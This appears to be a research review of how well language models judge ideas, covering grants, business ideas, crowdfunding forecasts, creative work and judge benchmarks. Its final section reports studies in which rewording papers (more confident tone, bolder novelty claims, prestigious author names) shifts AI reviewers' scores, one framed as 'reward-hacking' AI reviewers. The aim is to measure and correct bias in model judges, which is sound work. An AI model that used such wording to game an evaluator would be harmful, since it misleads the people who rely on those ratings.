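Gemma had less to read than the reviewers did because the funder supplied only the "vision" and "approach" sections, though the prompt still included questions about the team, the budget and ethics. It isn't clear that more text would have helped. Thelwall and colleagues describe an earlier test on 142 Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994, in which Gemma's correlation with experts was 0.33 using titles and summaries but 0.24 using full texts.

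A frontier model would probably do better, since in the study by Liu and colleagues, stronger models agreed more closely with experts. But those experts agreed with one another far more than grant reviewers do, so the improvement on grants could be smaller.

### Rejecting weak applications early

Thelwall and colleagues think the correlations are too weak for final funding decisions, but suggest a model could replace one reviewer or help reject the weakest applications early. La Caixa, a Spanish foundation, already uses models to pick out applications that are unlikely to succeed, and people quickly check these before rejecting them.

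Gemma would be a crude filter, though better than chance. If scores follow a bell curve, rejecting the fifth of applications that Gemma scored lowest would remove about 31% of the reviewers' bottom fifth and 11% of their top fifth, while a lottery would remove 20% of each. Reviewers would still have to read most of the weak applications, and the human check would have to catch the strong ones that Gemma rejected.

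People may not check a model's advice very critically. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with MIT Solve, which funds social ventures. They had 72 experts and 156 other volunteers screen 48 entries to a health competition, some with pass-or-fail advice from GPT-4. Screeners with the advice were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. On subjective criteria, they followed the advice 12 percentage points more often when GPT-4 gave reasons, and experts were as susceptible as everyone else. A screener who reads the model's reasons first is therefore not giving an independent second opinion. The entries had no known right answers, so we don't know whether the extra rejections were good decisions.

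A language model used as a filter can also be too strict. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (2026) describes a test on 959 proposals to a national programme, of which a committee had selected 323. The model judged whether each proposal's objectives fitted the programme's themes, with extra rules to exclude anything outside the programme's scope. This conservative filter wrongly excluded many of the proposals the committee had selected.

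### Whose standards for business ideas?

Experts on business ideas can disagree even more than grant reviewers do. Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, collected 3,109 scores from experts with at least five years' experience in the relevant field, covering 307 product ideas that AI systems had written from patents. For ideas based on language-processing patents, the experts' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.48 on market size and 0.33 on innovativeness, but −0.23 (worse than chance) on whether customers needed the product.

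Hirota and colleagues argue that the experts agreed better on which ideas were above average. They measured this with Jaccard similarity, the number of ideas on both experts' lists divided by the number on either list. But if each expert picked half the ideas at random, Jaccard similarity would be about 0.33 and alpha about 0, so a Jaccard value higher than alpha doesn't by itself show better agreement.

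The team then tried to predict each expert's scores with three kinds of judge. One had only the rubric. A pooled judge also had up to nine ideas scored by other experts, and a personalised judge had ideas scored by the expert whose scores it was trying to predict. All the examples came from different patents than the idea being judged.

With only a rubric, the four Qwen3 models often did little better than chance. Adding pooled examples usually helped, and personalised examples usually helped more. With GPT-5 mini, switching from pooled to personalised examples raised alpha from 0.19 to 0.40 for customer need and from 0.05 to 0.26 for market size, but made almost no difference for innovativeness. *Evaluating Creative Output With Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also found that GPT-4 needed a basic framework and rated examples to reach even moderate agreement with experts.

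Some of the gain could come from learning how harsh an expert is. In one case, an idea applied a patent for customisable software to medical records. The expert and the personalised judge both gave it 2 out of 5 for innovativeness, while the pooled judge gave it 4. The two judges described the idea in similar terms but applied different standards.

Harshness doesn't explain everything, though. The team also measured what share of the ideas in each expert's top half were in the judge's top half, which doesn't depend on how harsh or generous the expert is overall. Guessing would give about 50%.

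| Criterion | Pooled judge | Personalised judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical validity | 46% | 62% |
| Market size | 49% | 67% |
| Customer need | 61% | 62% |
| Innovativeness | 68% | 56% |

Personalised examples greatly improved the predictions for technical validity and market size. They made the predictions for innovativeness worse, perhaps because the experts agreed more about innovativeness than about most criteria, so other experts' scores were still informative.

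If experts disagree because they value different things, a pooled score may reflect a standard that none of them holds. An engineer might reject an idea that a strategist would back, and the average would hide the reason. A firm could instead run a separate model judge for each expert and have a manager decide which concern matters more. But these results only show that a model can imitate an expert. If an expert always overestimates demand, the model judge will too, and the firm would need to know how the products sold to distinguish that mistake from a difference in values, because agreement data can't.

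### Predicting which ventures raise money

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested language models' predictions against real outcomes on Kickstarter, a site where the public helps fund new products. They chose 30 US technology projects that had launched after the models' training data ended and were still raising money. GPT-5 condensed each campaign page into about 500 words, leaving out the product's name and the money raised so far. Nineteen models then compared every pair of projects in both orders and predicted which would raise more.

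For comparison, 346 people with management experience each judged three pairs, and the researchers combined their choices into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects on camera, without using AI or a search engine. The researchers published all the predictions before the results were known.

| Forecaster | Correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order | Share of the best possible total from five picks |
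| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers' combined ranking | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | Under 50% |

This is some of the strongest evidence that a model can judge untried ideas, because the models could not have memorised the results and several did well. GPT-5 and three of its variants scored between 0.67 and 0.71. Combining Gemini's ranking with the best investor's lowered the correlation to 0.67.

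The sample is small, however, and the 95% interval for Gemini's correlation runs from about 0.52 to 0.87. Gemini was also the best of 19 models, so luck probably raised its score. Its lead over the best investor could be due to chance (p = 0.063). On a second set of 26 projects, the correlations were lower, but Gemini and the GPT-5 models were again among the best. The investors also had to work from summaries, when they would normally meet the founders and ask questions.

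The last column depends heavily on a few projects. One raised $481,926, about 41% of the top five's total, so missing it greatly reduced the total for a set of picks. This helps explain how the managers could rank the projects poorly overall and still pick five that raised a lot.

Claude Opus 4.1, though a capable model, reached only 0.34, and its five picks raised less than half of the best possible total. A firm that chose it for its general reputation would have done worse than the best investor.

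Money raised is an imperfect measure of an idea's quality, because it also depends on the founders' existing audience and marketing, and a project can raise a lot of money without ever delivering a product. Still, it is closer to what an investor wants to know than another investor's opinion is. Csaszar and colleagues make this point about earlier work, including *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), which found that models could evaluate strategies at a level comparable to entrepreneurs and investors. Model and investor ratings of start-up pitches correlated at 0.52 in that research, but the models and investors could have been wrong in the same way.

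In Katcharovski's *Predicting Business Angel Early-Stage Decision Making Using AI*, language models scored 600 pitches from the television programme *Shark Tank* on eight factors. A classifier trained on those scores predicted with 85% accuracy whether the investors made a deal. The models' training data may have included some of the deals, and a deal doesn't show that the business succeeded. *VCBench* (2025) does use business outcomes, covering 9,000 start-up founders, but its profiles describe the founders' education and careers, so a model that is good at picking founders may not be good at judging their ideas.

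### Advertising and stories

In *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025), 678 advertising and marketing professionals made 11,012 blind comparisons of ideas that 16 models had written for 100 brands. A typical task was to propose a campaign in under 50 words. Three model judges also ranked the 16 models, and their rankings correlated weakly and inconsistently with the professionals' ranking.

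This result is weaker evidence about judging single ideas than it seems. The professionals preferred the top model's ideas to the bottom model's only about 61% of the time, and when the models being ranked are this close, even a good judge can easily put them in a different order. To find out whether a model can pick the better campaign, researchers would need to compare its choices with the professionals' on the same pairs.

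Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, compared ratings of individual works. They collected 100 short stories by people and 100 by five models, then had people and a model judge rate them without knowing who wrote them. The people's average creativity ratings were similar for the two groups, 3.16 out of 5 for the human stories and 3.27 for the AI stories. The model judge gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every AI story a 5, so its scores couldn't help anyone choose between the AI stories.

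For the human-written stories, the judge's ratings had a Kendall correlation with people's ratings of 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order, so without ties, 0.23 would mean that the judge ordered about 61% of pairs the same way people did. The judge also seemed to use different criteria for creativity than people did. Its creativity scores were most closely related to how elaborate a story was and unrelated to surprise, while people linked creativity with novelty, originality and surprise.

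Model judges don't always favour AI stories. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, found that a judge gave human-written plots an average of 2.69 and AI plots 2.02. The AI plots came from a collection known for weak pacing and repetitive story arcs, which may have made them easy to mark down. The judge also scored unconventional solutions to practical problems higher than conventional ones (3.02 against 2.60). But it gave almost identical scores to accepted and rejected research papers (2.84 and 2.85), which the team had matched for soundness and presentation. Ratings were consistent across three runs only 40% of the time.

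### Short creativity tests

Models do better on standard creativity tests, such as the Alternative Uses Task, in which people list unusual uses for an ordinary object and a judge scores each answer's originality. Addis et al. (2026) had ChatGPT rate creative-industry workers' drawings and their answers to verbal and mathematical tasks. They used the Consensual Assessment Technique, in which experts score the work independently and their shared judgement serves as the standard. Replacing one of the experts with ChatGPT did not reduce agreement among the judges.

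Falk, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Hackathons Foster Creativity*, point out that answers to such tests are short and similar in form, unlike the projects people build at hackathons (short, intensive design events). A judge can compare hundreds of uses for a brick directly, but hackathon projects may have different purposes and users, so the judge first has to decide what would count as success for each.

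Even short tests don't guarantee good ratings. Bhat and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the overall Kendall correlation between models and people was around 0.50, equivalent to agreeing on the order of 75% of pairs when there are no ties. Correlations on individual tasks ranged from −0.21 to 1.00.

### Agreement, outcomes and the purpose of the rating

The table compares five uses of model raters by how far people agree, whether an outcome arrives, and what the rater has to do.

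| Use | Agreement among people | Outcome | Task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grant applications | Low (0.24 between reviewers) | Years later, for funded projects only | Screen, then pick winners |
| Product ideas | Below chance on some criteria | Only if a firm develops the product | Mostly screen |
| Kickstarter projects | Uneven (0.16 to 0.69 between investors) | Within weeks | Rank all projects |
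| Advertising ideas | Weak shared preferences | Only if a client runs the campaign | Pick winners |
| Creativity tests | High enough to set the standard | None | Score every answer |

The best models predicted the Kickstarter results well even though the investors' rankings correlated with one another at only 0.34 on average, so low agreement among experts doesn't mean that a model will fail. Having a known outcome matters more than expert agreement, because users can then check which models are good at the task. A funder that has only reviewers' scores can't tell whether the model or the reviewers are wrong when they disagree.

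Screening out weak entries is usually easier than picking winners, because weak entries are often vague or off-topic, which a reader can see in the text. *Can AI Help in Ideation* examined 4,191 ideas from 21 innovation contests. A simple statistical model could efficiently remove ideas that experts considered bad, but even the best earlier models couldn't match experts in choosing the best ones. The Kickstarter forecasts covered both tasks. A fifth of the projects raised less than $100, so many pairs compared a near-total failure with a project that raised thousands.

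A firm with records of past decisions may gain more from using them to weight its experts' ratings than from adding a language model. Yang, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Augment or Substitute Human Experts in Idea Screening*, studied 74,436 ideas from 153 contests for major advertisers, using the experts' ratings and the clients' final choices. A system that combined a language model with a statistical model trained on those records could cut the experts' work by 28.4%. The researchers attribute only 3.8% of that saving directly to the language model. The rest came from giving more weight to the experts whose scores best matched the clients' choices.

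## Do models that score higher on benchmarks judge ideas better?

A model can score well on GPQA or FrontierMath without comparing two answers. Since 2023, researchers have also built benchmarks for judging, in which a model reads several responses to a request and picks the best. A high score on one of these seems to be better evidence that a model can rate ideas, though still limited, because most of the items have a correct answer and a choice between untried ideas usually doesn't.

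### From people's preferences to correct answers

MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues released in 2023, was one of the first benchmarks for models as judges. It has 80 two-part requests for chatbots. In one, the chatbot has to write a travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. People compared pairs of responses, and a model judge counted as right if it chose the response that people preferred. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

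Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, objected that people's preferences are a poor standard for hard questions, because people in a hurry may choose a longer or more plausible answer over the correct one. Their benchmark uses exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming problems, all with known answers or automatic tests. The team had GPT-4o answer each question several times, kept the questions it got right on only some attempts, and paired a right response with a wrong one. In a typical item, the judge might read two similarly written solutions to a logic puzzle, only one of which reaches the correct answer.

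The benchmark has 350 pairs. The judge sees each pair in both orders and gets no credit if its choice depends on the order. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o scored 51%. The best model in the paper, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 81% when it reasoned at length and 71% when it reasoned briefly. These models are about two years old, and current ones would probably do better.

RewardBench, also from 2024, tests reward models on pairs of responses. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by using four responses, usually with only one correct, so that guessing scores 25%. Some items add a rule to a request, such as "Answer without the letter u", and a program checks which response obeys it. For mathematics, the team took the majority answer across attempts and checked every item by hand. For factual accuracy, two models had to agree on whether a response was accurate.

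In the paper's 2025 results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a small reward model, scored highest at 84.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% and Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5%, so a small model trained to judge could beat much more capable general models.

Malik and colleagues also tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models perform in use. A model wrote 16 answers to each question from seven other benchmarks, and 113 reward models each picked the answer they rated highest. Those with higher RewardBench 2 scores tended to pick better answers (a correlation of 0.87). An automated research system makes a similar choice when it filters ideas, but most of the seven benchmarks have checkable answers. The scores were less good at predicting which reward model would work best for training another model. Reward models that scored from 50% to 68% gave similar results, and some with high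 scores did badly because their base model differed from the model being trained.

### When there is no correct answer

On a JudgeBench item, the judge can work out the answer and see which response matches it. GPT-4o scored 57% when prompted to write its own answer first, up from 51%. A judge can't do this with two untried research ideas, because neither the results nor their importance is known yet.

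Tan and colleagues propose that judges consider first whether a response follows the request, then whether it is correct, and consider style only when responses are equal on both. By this rule, "Barcelona" is a better reply than "1+1=2" to a question about the capital of Spain, because it at least attempts an answer. Two competent research proposals will often tie on the first two criteria, since both answer the funding call and neither contains a false statement. They may still differ greatly in how likely their methods are to work and how much their results would matter. The rule covers neither difference, so a judge that followed it would have to choose between them on style.

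One part of RewardBench 2 comes closer to rating ideas. It uses questions with several right answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. A good judge should score every right answer above any wrong one, without strongly preferring one right answer to another. A rater of ideas needs the same restraint, because several ideas in a pool may be equally good. The test still differs from rating ideas because its designers already knew which answers were right.

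### Solving a problem and judging an answer

To test whether recognising a right answer is easier than finding one, Tan and colleagues had four models answer the JudgeBench questions themselves. The table compares the percentage of questions each model solved with the percentage of pairs it judged correctly.

| Model | Maths: solved | Maths: judged | Coding: solved | Coding: judged | All: solved | All: judged |
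| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61 | 66 | 88 | 64 | 65 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63 | 70 | 67 | 50 | 58 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 59 | 75 | 74 | 60 | 55 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38 | 64 | 64 | 26 | 40 | 47 |

Overall, the models that solved more problems also judged better. The two scores are close for most models, but they don't reflect equal skill, because a model that guesses will judge at least 25% of pairs correctly but almost never write a working program.

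Although the samples are small (56 pairs in mathematics and 42 in coding), all four models judged mathematics better than they solved it, but solved coding problems more often than they picked the correct program. This is likely because a wrong step in a calculation is visible on the page, while a bug may appear only when the program runs. A research plan is often more like a program, because its worst fault may appear only when someone carries it out.

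Models may also judge their own work less accurately than other models' work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 64% of pairs correctly when GPT-4o had written the responses, but only 45% when Claude had written them. Part of this drop came from Claude's pairs being harder in general, since GPT-4o also scored slightly lower on them than on its own.

*J4R* (2025) criticises JudgeBench for its size and narrow range of subjects, and introduces a benchmark that adds causal, inductive and common-sense reasoning. A rater of hypotheses needs all three, so the new benchmark is more relevant to judging ideas.

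### Does general ability carry over to ideas?

Within a single study, stronger models usually judge ideas better. In the test by Liu and colleagues, the correlation with experts rose from 0.43 for the weakest model to 0.59 for the strongest. In *Tampered ML*, the newest Claude models picked the sounder plan nearly twice as often as Opus 4.6 did.

Progress is less steady on other tests. When Sternlicht and colleagues had models judge the novelty of single ideas, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 scored lower than the older GPT-5.1. In the soundness test by Ho and colleagues, GPT-5.4 approved far fewer unsound plans than Claude Opus 4.6, but mostly because it had a stricter threshold.

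High scores on benchmarks of judging don't reliably predict how well a model judges ideas either. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored 78.4% on RewardBench 2, but Bao and colleagues found that it predicted scientists' preferences between hypotheses at close to chance, well behind their own reward model. Both models started from Qwen3, Skywork's with 8 billion parameters and theirs with 14 billion, so most of the difference probably comes from whose preferences they learned.

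Task-specific training improved the forecasts even more in the study by Mule and colleagues, but much of the gain disappeared in other fields. If a funder has thousands of its own expert ratings, a small model trained on them may therefore judge ideas better than the top-scoring model on a general benchmark, but only for the kind of proposal those experts rated.

### Arguments that no experiment can settle

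In philosophy and some AI safety research, nobody can check the conclusion, but experts can still judge the arguments. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) introduces LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset of short position texts and objections to them. Experts rated each objection on several qualities, including how central its target was to the position and how successfully it attacked that target.

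One position is that facts alone can imply a moral conclusion. The argument for it has two premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. An objection in the dataset is that the first premise already contains a moral claim. This is wrong, because that premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. The moral claim comes from the second premise, which implies that her moral beliefs are true. Three experts gave the objection 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and praised its insight.

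More capable models generally rated the objections better. The main error measure counts the pairs of objections that a model puts in the wrong order, giving more weight to pairs that the expert scored further apart. The error was 0.173 for random ratings, 0.146 for GPT-4o and 0.080 for GPT-5. But extra reasoning made little difference and sometimes increased the error. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train models' reasoning mainly on mathematics and coding, and that it doesn't carry over well to arguments like these.

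The models may have relied partly on style. Objections written by models were disproportionately weak, and long ones written by the researchers were almost always strong, so a judge could do fairly well by recognising who wrote each one. One researcher also supplied most of the ratings.

By August 2026, models had improved considerably. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combined a larger version of LMCA, which counts for 60% of the index, with tests of logical consistency and decision theory. The LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Epoch AI reports an estimated ceiling of about 85 for this score because the experts' ratings are noisy. If the other two tests have a ceiling of 100, the ceiling for the whole index is about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100). Claude Opus 5 led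 the index with 73.6, and scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024.

Smaller models can also do well on simpler arguments. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a judge with 31 billion parameters rated arguments from an established dataset. Its ratings had Kendall correlations of 0.45 to 0.47 with those of three experts, whose ratings had correlations of 0.43 to 0.55 with each other.

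### Choosing between AI safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests the ability to judge whether a project deserves months of work, which is a different skill from judging whether an objection defeats an argument. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety experiments, each in response to a question such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident about both scores and had placed them at least two points apart.

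Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal in an estimated 77% of pairs. Claude Fable 5 did best among the models, with 60%. The others, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, which had led the Conceptual Reasoning Index that same month, were not clearly better than chance. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the ranking of models is uncertain. The gap between most models and the researchers is too large to be explained by this error.

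Much of Fable 5's difficulty came from pairs of proposals written for the same question. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs written for different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs right. The models tended to choose the proposal that answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

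More reasoning raised Fable 5's overall score from 48% to 60%, but no other model improved consistently. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* argued for more effort on both sides, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 couldn't search the web. Opus 4.6 had also filtered out proposals it considered weak, which may have put the models at a disadvantage because the remaining proposals may have differed mainly in ways that similar models find hard to detect.

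The researchers often disagreed too, agreeing on only 53% of pairs before discussion. From the discussions, Baig and colleagues attributed 17% of the disagreements to misreading, 23% to different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, and 21% to different views about how to weigh importance, novelty and tractability. A more capable model should misread less and may predict better how techniques and AI systems will behave, but greater capability can't settle how much novelty should count.

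### What models propose

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked for research taste in the ideas that models write. The team collected papers published up to the end of 2025 in four areas of AI research, including code generation and automated research. Six models searched those papers and wrote proposals. The team then compared more than 90,000 proposals with papers published between January and August 2026.

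The first comparison used the Jaccard similarity between a proposal's citations and a paper's. The team found the closest paper for each proposal and the closest proposal for each paper, averaged the similarities in each direction, and combined the two averages into a score that is high only if both are high.

For the second comparison, a model summarised each idea in five parts: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model compared each 2026 paper with the five proposals most similar to it. A part counted as matched if at least one of those proposals agreed with it. Each match had a weight of −log₂ p, where p is the share of 2026 papers that match another 2026 paper on that part, so rarer matches counted for more. Among papers on machine learning systems, 28% matched another on the problem and 4% on the approach, so the weights were about 1.8 and 4.6.

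The team also measured how closely the 2026 papers matched one another and used the result as the human level. On average, the proposals reached about 26% of that level for citations and 18% for ideas. The human level for ideas is low, because the papers matched one another on only 11% to 14% of the weighted parts. Human authors also had an advantage, because someone publishing in August 2026 could read papers from that spring, which the models could not search.

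The proposals matched the papers' problems and motivations much more often than their approaches. One 2026 paper dealt with models made of many "experts", some of which the computer has to fetch from slower memory. The paper's method was to retrain the part that selects experts to reuse recent ones. A proposal from Qwen3.8-27B addressed the same problem by predicting which experts to load next, without changing the model. Another proposal from Qwen matched the paper's approach, but such matches were rare. Even with up to 17 times as many proposals, approaches still matched less often than problems and motivations.

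Newer models did not match more ideas. The two oldest, Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged about 26% of the human level. The four newer ones averaged 14%, even though their training data might have included some of the 2026 papers. But the models came from different developers and varied in size, and none was a flagship model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, so the comparison can't show that progress within one developer's models has stopped.

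Matching is also a poor measure of quality by itself. Llama 4 Scout matched the most ideas, but blind reviewers gave its proposals the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100, compared with 49.5 for the 2026 papers. A vague proposal may match more papers because its problem and motivation fit many of them.

Reviewers rated matched proposals 15 points below the corresponding papers for expected success, while the gap for unmatched proposals was 26 points. This suggests that the unmatched proposals were usually weaker, rather than good ideas that researchers had overlooked. However, reviewers identified 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, which could have influenced their ratings. The comparison may also favor the papers, because authors usually publish an approach after finding that it works.

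IdeaTaste is only indirect evidence about model raters, because a rater has to recognise a good idea but doesn't have to think of it. A model that would never propose retraining the expert selector might still prefer that approach when it sees both options. The novelty tests gave mixed results on whether models recognise good ideas. Gemini usually favoured generated research questions, while Claude Opus 4.6 usually favoured human ideas. A direct test would have models trained before 2026 choose between their own unmatched proposals and the 2026 papers, with the papers rewritten as proposals without results.

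### Choosing evidence for a rating task

A benchmark supports using a model as a rater only if the benchmark's items require the same kind of judgement as the rating task. The table lists the closest evidence for several tasks.

| Rating task | Closest evidence | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check a calculation or factual claim | JudgeBench | Every item has a correct answer |
| Pick the sounder of two similar plans | Tampered ML | Real proposals rarely come in matched pairs |
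| Approve or reject a plan | SoundnessBench, using approval rates for both sound and unsound plans | Most labels come from reviews of finished papers |
| Judge novelty | Sternlicht and colleagues' human and mixed sets | Results depend on the prompt |
| Predict which method will work better | Wen and colleagues' paired results | Covers only AI research |
| Assess an objection to an argument | LMCA | One person supplied most of the ratings |
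| Choose an AI safety project | TASTE | Only 92 pairs, all written by one model |

RewardBench 2 is most useful for choosing a judge of chatbot responses. IdeaTaste is more relevant to choosing a model that writes ideas, provided reviewers also rate the quality of what it writes. None of these benchmarks closely matches the needs of a grant programme in medicine or history, where a high score is mainly a reason to test a model on the programme's own past applications.

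## What besides quality changes a model's rating?

A model can rate the same idea differently depending on the order in which two proposals appear, how confident the writing sounds, who is named as the author, and how the prompt is worded. Researchers measure these effects by giving a model versions of the same material that differ in one feature and comparing the ratings. Most of these tests use finished papers, summaries or chatbot responses, so they are only a rough guide to how models would rate untried ideas.

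### Order

When a model compares two ideas, it answers by predicting the next words, and its training may make "the first" or "the second" a more likely answer whatever the ideas are. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs in both orders. When ties weren't allowed, GPT-OSS-120b contradicted itself by picking the same position both times on 24% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so on 53%. These figures include indecision as well as bias, since a judge that chose at random would contradict itself on 50% of pairs without favouring either position.

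A better measure of position bias is how far the first position's share of wins is from 50%. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a gap of 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen3-8B. Frontier and reasoning models generally had smaller gaps. The direction also varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured whatever came second, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no preference.

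*The Format is the Filter* (2026) gives a simple way to separate a judge's preference from its position bias. The judge's verdict runs from +2 (the first is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). Suppose the judge prefers idea X by q and favours the first position by b. Its verdict is q + b when X comes first and −q + b when X comes second, so

q = (v₁ − v₂) / 2 and b = (v₁ + v₂) / 2

where v₁ and v₂ are the two verdicts. If the judge calls X much better when X comes first (+2) and declares a tie when X comes second (0), both q and b are 1. The judge slightly prefers X, and the other half of X's original lead came from its position.

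Swapping the order and combining the verdicts therefore cancels the bias if the bias is about the same for every pair. But this can't create a preference the judge doesn't have. *OSCAR* (2026) describes a judge that chose the first response more than 99% of the time. That judge could pick the same winner in both orders for at most about 2% of pairs, so combining its verdicts would leave nearly every pair tied.

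### Length and tone

Liu and colleagues found that lengthening an idea's description can raise its rating. A likely reason is that developers train chatbots on preferences, and reward models tend to favour longer responses. Wen and colleagues, however, found only a slight bias towards longer ideas in their trained predictor.

Whether complex prose affects ratings is less certain. Kousha and Thelwall found in earlier work that, in many fields, complex abstracts were more strongly associated with higher ChatGPT scores than with higher expert scores. But when Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, had models rewrite 120 conference papers in more complex or simpler language, average scores changed by only about 0.02 points out of 10. The earlier association may reflect other differences between the abstracts.

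Tone has a clearer effect. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 ICLR 2026 submissions in a confident style and in a cautious one, with instructions to keep the scientific content the same. Six models reviewed each version separately. All six gave the higher score to the confident version more often than to the cautious one. The table gives the percentage of papers for four of the models, with a pass mark of 4.5 out of 10.

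| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Only confident version passed | Only cautious version passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 6 | 21.0 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 8 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36 | 27 | 15.1 | 10.1 |
| GLM-4.7 | 55 | 19 | 19.6 | 7.9 |

Some of these changes are noise. Gemini's scores varied a lot even when it reviewed the same paper repeatedly, so the 5-percentage-point difference between its last two columns is a better guide to the effect of tone than the 15.1% alone. For Sonnet 4.6, the difference is 18 points.

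The models seem to penalise caution more than they reward confidence. All six scored the cautious versions below the original papers, but only two scored the confident versions significantly above them. The cautious versions were further from normal academic writing, with 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words compared with 1.5 in the originals. A reader could reasonably take so much hedging as a sign that the authors doubted their results, so some of the effect may not be bias.

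The researchers also compared versions with the features of native and non-native academic English, both grammatically correct. None of the six models significantly preferred either version. The test could have detected a preference, because GPT-5.5 scored the native version higher 6.8 times as often as the non-native one when the researchers told it to give substantial weight to style.

### Claims of novelty

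Kousha and Thelwall tested whether ChatGPT gives higher scores to articles whose abstracts claim novelty, using its scores for the 99,245 articles from the UK's 2021 research assessment. A small model picked out 810 of 30,303 common three-word phrases that seemed to claim novelty. The researchers kept the 282 that they both considered clear, such as "a novel approach". About 17.5% of the abstracts contained at least one of these phrases.

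ChatGPT gave these articles higher average scores in all four broad subject groups, by 0.08 to 0.11 on the four-star scale. The gap was mainly in originality. In the health and life sciences, articles with the phrases scored 0.116 higher for originality but only 0.002 higher for rigour.

This pattern could arise because ChatGPT accepts authors' claims of originality, or because researchers who do original work are more likely to call it original. Longer abstracts may add to the gap, since they have more room for such phrases and may score higher anyway. Kousha and Thelwall therefore don't conclude that the phrases caused the higher scores.

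They also compared each article's ChatGPT rank with the rank of its department's average score from the national assessment. Articles with novelty phrases did better under ChatGPT in 33 of 34 fields. But every article in a department gets the same average, so this doesn't show that ChatGPT overrated the articles with novelty phrases.

To test whether wording causes a change in scores, Li and colleagues changed the claims in their 120 papers and left the research alone. Bolder claims of novelty raised the average score from five model reviewers by 0.19 points out of 10, and more cautious claims lowered it by 0.35. GPT-5.5's average scores moved by less than 0.2 points in either direction. Wording can therefore change a model's score for a machine-learning paper, but this experiment doesn't measure how much of the gap in the UK study came from wording.

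### Names and reputations

A model may learn from its training data that famous institutions produce highly cited work, and then treat a name as evidence of quality. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) attributed each paper once to a senior researcher and once to an undergraduate. In the condition with the largest effect, Mistral Small 22B scored the senior researcher's version higher for 44% of papers and never scored the undergraduate's higher. Llama 3.1 70B gave the two versions the same score for over 90% of papers. In *Prestige over merit* (2025), GPT-4o mini gave identical manuscripts lower scores when they were attributed to less prestigious institutions.

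These are old or small models, so the results may not apply to current ones. Laboratory names hardly affected Wen and colleagues' predictor.

### A model's own ideas

Models often score their own output higher than other models' output. They may favour text that seems familiar, or recognise their own output and favour it. Their output may also be better than the other models'.

Researchers have several ways to separate these explanations. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's score for its own response with a "gold" score that stands in for true quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares, on questions the judge got wrong, how often it prefers its own wrong answer and how often it prefers a similar model's wrong answer. Most of the apparent self-preference in that study came from the judge's difficulty with hard questions.

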